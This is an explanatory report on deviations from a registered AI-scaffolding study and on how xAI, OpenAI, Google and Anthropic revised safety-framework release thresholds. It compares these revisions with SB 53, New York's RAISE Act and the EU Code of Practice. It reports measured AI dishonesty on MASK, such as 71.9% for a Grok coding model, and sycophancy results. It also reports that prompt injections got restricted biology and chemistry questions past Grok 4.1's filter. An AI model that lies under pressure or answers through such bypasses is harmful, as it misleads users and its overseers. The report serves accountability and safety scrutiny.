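**The sycophancy benchmark.** The items Gringras first registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be factual questions about AI. Gringras replaced them with questions in which a user states an opinion, and registered the change in an addendum. The replacement was necessary because the original items did not measure sycophancy, but it came after data collection had begun.

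This weakens the sycophancy findings, including the result that map-reduce lowered resistance to sycophancy by 16.8 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 in Llama 4. The March version also lists the registered prediction about sycophancy as contradicted by the results, while the October revision lists it as confirmed. Gringras kept the factual questions as a control that scaffolds were not expected to affect, but a control chosen at that stage is less convincing than one named at the start. The main map-reduce result is unaffected because it holds when the analysis excludes sycophancy.

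Gringras added Mistral Large 2 to the five registered models before unblinding. Without it, averaging the published results for each model gives a loss of roughly 0.2 or 0.3 points for both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold, instead of 0.8, and about 7.5 points for map-reduce. Adding Mistral therefore accounts for most of the two small effects but almost none of the large one. Excluding Claude Opus 4.6 also makes both small effects nonsignificant. This check matters because Gringras built most of the testing software with help from Opus.

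The plan specified a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is. Gringras instead used a simpler logistic regression, adjusted for the same question appearing many times. The files needed to check how well the registered model fitted are unavailable. A different reasonable model would be very unlikely to change the conclusion about map-reduce, because its P value is so small, but it might change the conclusions about the two small effects, which have P values of 0.017.

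Gringras registered a second protocol for an experiment to find out why scaffolds change scores. Six models answered 600 questions with increasingly forceful instructions to check their answers for bias or misconceptions. The most forceful instructions about bias lowered BBQ accuracy in every model, by between 2.3 and 22 points. The most forceful instructions about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in every model, by up to 18.7 points.

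The protocol called for specific statistical tests and for excluding technical errors and unreadable answers. Gringras did not run those tests or make those exclusions, and the October revision describes the results as "descriptive and not confirmatory". The March version had called the experiment a confirmatory trial on fresh questions, but all 600 questions were also in the main study. The results went in the same direction across six models, which makes the explanation plausible, but it still needs to be tested on new questions with the full registered analysis.

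## How AI developers have changed release thresholds

Readers have reason to trust some findings less when a researcher departs from a registered plan, as Gringras did. An AI developer that departs from its own safety rules may release a model it would have held back under them.

Developers publish these rules in safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as guidelines in which developers "prespecify capabilities" that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. A framework works as a decision rule with three parts:

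- a threshold, such as the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon
- a test of whether a model has reached it, such as comparing how far novices get through a simulated attack with and without the model
- a safeguard that the developer must then have in place, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security against theft

A developer whose model reaches the threshold can avoid the required safeguard by raising the threshold, changing the test, weakening the safeguard, or deciding that the rule does not cover this model. It can also interpret the existing wording more narrowly. If the developer announces a change, readers can see it, but they cannot tell from the announcement alone whether test results prompted it.

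At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading developers promised governments that they would write such frameworks and keep to them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that several have broken this promise. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that has accused some of these companies of breaking their rules, so this is one side's account of the dispute.

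### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models. In the framework it published on 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model keep "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model lies under pressure. The evaluator records the model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A model that gives conflicting answers in the neutral setting therefore gets a lower rate, because the evaluator can't tell what it believes and so can't count its answer under pressure as a lie.

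The limit was lenient, since a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argued that MASK also has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risks from misaligned AI. But the rule was clear enough that anyone could check a published score against it.

Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), a safety report on a new coding model. The card reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9%, measured on the final version before release, and did not mention the 50% limit. xAI wrote that the score raised no serious concerns because it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

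This narrowed the rule, which had no exception for coding models. xAI also undercut the reason in the same card by saying it had run most of its usual safety tests because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model acts on a computer than when it only talks.

The framework did include a clause that might have allowed the release. xAI had written that the expected benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. Its example was giving a model with dangerous hacking skills to trusted defenders. The model card neither cited this clause nor weighed benefits against risks. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the release as a violation.

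In November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* reported rates of 49% for the version that reasons before answering and 46% for the version that does not. The older Grok 4 had scored 43%. Both new versions met the limit as written, but the rule did not account for sampling error. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval around 49% runs from about 46% to 52%. In a drug trial, the whole interval would have to lie below the limit, so the reasoning version would have failed. To pass, it would have needed to score 46.9% or lower.

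The framework's other numerical limit was also open to interpretation. Models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but the framework did not specify whether this limit applied to questions containing a prompt injection, a trick meant to get past filters. In tests, Grok 4.1's input filter, which is meant to block restricted questions, missed 3% of the biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When the questions included a prompt injection, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. The model itself may have refused some of the questions the filter missed, so these are not final answer rates.

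### How the limit disappeared

xAI kept the MASK limit in the framework that xAI (2025) issued on 30 December to comply with a new Californian law. The measure changed before the limit did.

| Date | Document | Measure | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Framework | MASK | Must be below 50% |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 card | MASK | 71.9% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 card | MASK | 49% and 46% |
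| 30 December 2025 | Framework | MASK | Must be below 50% |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 card | A "modified version" of MASK | 27% |
| 30 June 2026 | Framework | None named | No limit |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 card | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | Grok 4.6 card | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does not explain how xAI modified the test. It compares the new model's 27% with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure that Grok 4 had in the Grok 4.1 card. Either the modification made no difference to Grok 4, or xAI compared scores from two different tests. The comparison also leaves out Grok 4.1, which had done worse than Grok 4. People could use Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several working together, but xAI reported no MASK score for the multi-agent version because the test interfered with its instructions. The framework then in force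 had no exception for a version that could not take the test.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June does not mention MASK and no longer includes the limit on biology and chemistry questions. xAI now compares its results with "risk tiers" that the document does not list, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The document does not explain why xAI removed the old limits.

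Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) called the dishonesty score "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It also introduced MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This change is sensible, because an actor reading a villain's lines is not lying, but someone has to decide when role-play is obvious. xAI has not published any model's score under both the old and new rules, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from the new scoring rather than a more honest model.

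xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a list of changes showing that xAI corrected the MASK result five days after publication. The list is good practice, although it does not give the original figure.

### Disputed readings at OpenAI and Google

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Critics argued that the framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions by the model itself rather than misuse by its users.

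According to Gallagher, OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29 of the report, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI told critics that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

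OpenAI's reading adds a second condition to the rule, so fewer models would need the safeguards. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If a safeguard depends on a test that does not exist, the developer has to decide what to assume without it. Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty in May 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a danger threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

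OpenAI had also made its thresholds depend on what other companies do. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

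OpenAI revised this policy openly and stated the trigger in advance. But unlike the rules in an adaptive clinical trial, the clause does not fix the size of the adjustment, so outsiders cannot work out beforehand which safeguards a future model will have.

Google's dispute was about when a model needs new tests. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked about new risk evaluations, Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further safety tests and that they confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update,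 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the timing alone does not prove it.

### Anthropic's changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy assigns stricter AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, to more dangerous models. In that version, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would always write the next set of rules before needing them.

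When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, it had not fully kept a promise from its 2023 policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force gave capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" promised in 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had changed the system in October 2024. Obsolete first reported that Anthropic's version history did not note the dropped promise, then clarified that a marked-up copy linked from the same page did discuss it.

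Anthropic openly revised the promise in October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4, the model to which the promise would have applied. Anthropic could have made the change easier to find, but the timing gives little reason to suspect that Opus 4's results influenced it.

Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights".

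Anthropic weakened the required safeguard but kept the capability threshold the same. It called the change minor, arguing that theft contributes little to the danger ASL-3 was mainly meant to address, amateurs using the model to make weapons. Critics answered that a thief might want the model for other reasons and then let it spread. They also pointed out that the exemption could cover a large share of technical staff, since Anthropic had not said how many people had such access.

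The date of the change raised the suspicion that Anthropic revised the old standard because it could not meet it. One innocent explanation is that Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. Anthropic made the revision openly, publishing the new text with the changes marked, but outsiders had only eight days to object.

When Obsolete asked whether Anthropic could rewrite its commitments at any time, the company's spokesperson said it had a defined process. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. This is more formal than one executive's decision, but everyone who decides is part of the company's own governance.

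### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the central commitment to pause development if the company could not meet the required safeguards. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reports. If a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic might have had to stop while its rivals continued. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

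His account reveals a problem with any strict threshold that a company applies to itself. The more crossing the threshold would harm the company, the more it gains from a test that fails to detect the capability. Weak prompting alone can produce such a result without necessarily breaking any rule. Drug companies face the same temptation, but a regulator reviews their data before approving the product.

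Version 3.0 reduces the pressure by making a positive test less damaging to Anthropic, which may lead to more honest testing. But it also removes the consequence that made the threshold matter. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and let an outside body make the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold, although it would still have been the only company facing a pause.

### What each company knew at the time

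The central question is whether a company had seen the relevant results when it changed a release threshold, and the public record often does not show this.

| Change | Type | What the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| xAI exempts its coding model, August 2025 | Scope | It had the 71.9% score. |
| xAI changes how it measures dishonesty, April and July 2026 | Definition of the measure | Unknown. xAI has not published when it chose the new versions. |
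| xAI removes the 50% limit, June 2026 | Threshold, in a published revision | Its latest published score, 27%, was well within the limit. Whether it had tested Grok 4.5 on the old measure is unknown. |
| OpenAI allows for rivals' behaviour, April 2025 | Open revision | The clause was about future releases. Whether OpenAI had one in mind is unknown. |
| OpenAI interprets its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Disputed reading | It had rated the model High by the time it published this reading. Whether it had always read the rule this way is unknown. |
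| Anthropic drops its promise on ASL-4, October 2024 | Open revision | Opus 4 was seven months from release. |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Safeguard, in an open revision | Opus 4 was eight days from release. Whether Anthropic had finished its tests, or was failing the old standard, is unknown. |
| Anthropic drops the pause, February 2026 | Open revision | It had years of results from earlier models. No public evidence links the change to one result. |

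Only xAI's exemption for its coding model clearly came after the result it concerned. When xAI announced the model, it wrote that it had quietly released it the week before under the codename "sonic" and had since deployed several new versions. Some version was therefore in public use around the time xAI published the limit, but it is unclear whether xAI already had a MASK score for it. If it did, the company adopted a rule that it knew its next product would break.

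Another criterion in Evans's test for changes to a clinical trial is who makes the decision. In every case here, the company that wanted to release the model made the decision.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not set the thresholds or require notice before a change, so a developer can see a result, loosen its threshold and release the model before it publishes the justification.

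The law, as quoted in xAI's December 2025 framework, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. xAI's previous framework had focused on events with more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage, so the law made the company's definition stricter.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. The state amended it to resemble California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

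The European Union's Code of Practice calls for more detail. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When they change a framework, they record how and why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Much of this can stay confidential, so the risk tiers missing from xAI's public framework may appear in a version that only regulators see.

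A duty to follow a published framework can also encourage companies to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards tied to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, but that finding would show little about whether its models were safe.

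The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company like OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion in early 2026. No independent body settles disputes such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before release. Gallagher proposes borrowing from accounting. In the United States, a private board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, and companies do not write the rules they are audited against.

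### The case for flexibility

Developers wrote their first thresholds before they knew much about the models the thresholds would cover. As models get closer to a dangerous capability, developers may learn more and reasonably conclude that a rule was too strict or measured the wrong thing, and keeping a poor test because it was chosen early would not make anyone safer. Critics of xAI's MASK limit, for example, doubted that MASK measured catastrophic risk at all.

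The policy analyst Dean Ball makes a similar argument about legislation. He sees SB 53's lack of prescribed standards as a strength, because AI changes too fast for lawmakers to know which standards are best. Another view is that voluntary frameworks are useful mainly because they show how a company is weighing risks at a given moment, and that companies would write vaguer frameworks if they could never revise them.

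These are good arguments for changing rules between models, but weaker ones for changing a rule just before it applies. A late change leaves outsiders little time to criticise it, and they cannot tell whether the developer changed its mind honestly or because the new rule was convenient. A developer could largely avoid this problem by judging the current model under the old rule and starting the new rule with the next model, much as the FDA did when it replaced its ceilings for diabetes drugs. If the old test is broken, the developer can publish the model's scores on both the old and new versions.

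Competition is a harder objection to answer. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate rules that reduced returns. Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 fits the prediction fairly well. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses and may do little to reduce the danger, since its rivals keep building. This is a reason for several companies to adopt thresholds together.

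### Perplexity as a shared measure

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November 2026 that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

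Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The evaluator gives the model a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*), where *n* = *N*.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better predictions lower the perplexity. Perplexity has some advantages as a shared threshold. Any developer can calculate it without a grader, and it can show small improvements where scores on an ordinary test would already be near the maximum.

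Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This training can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

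Perplexity also needs as precise a definition as any clinical endpoint, because its value depends on the unit of text. If a model has a perplexity of 8 when each word is one token, the same predictions give a perplexity of √8, or about 2.8, when each word is split into two tokens. The developers would have to agree on the unit, a secret set of texts that no model had trained on, and which version of each model to test. Further training often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a developer near the limit could test the finished product instead of the earlier version that predicts better.

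Kaplan's figures also show how a fixed threshold can become outdated. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer. If the company counts operations as the law does, those models fall outside the definition.

The developers have not yet agreed on a limit. Anthropic has published its scores, and each company presumably knows its own, so whoever proposes a limit will be able to work out which models it would keep from release. The developers could reduce this problem by setting the limit well beyond any existing model's score, and by giving an outside body the test texts before anyone trains the next model.
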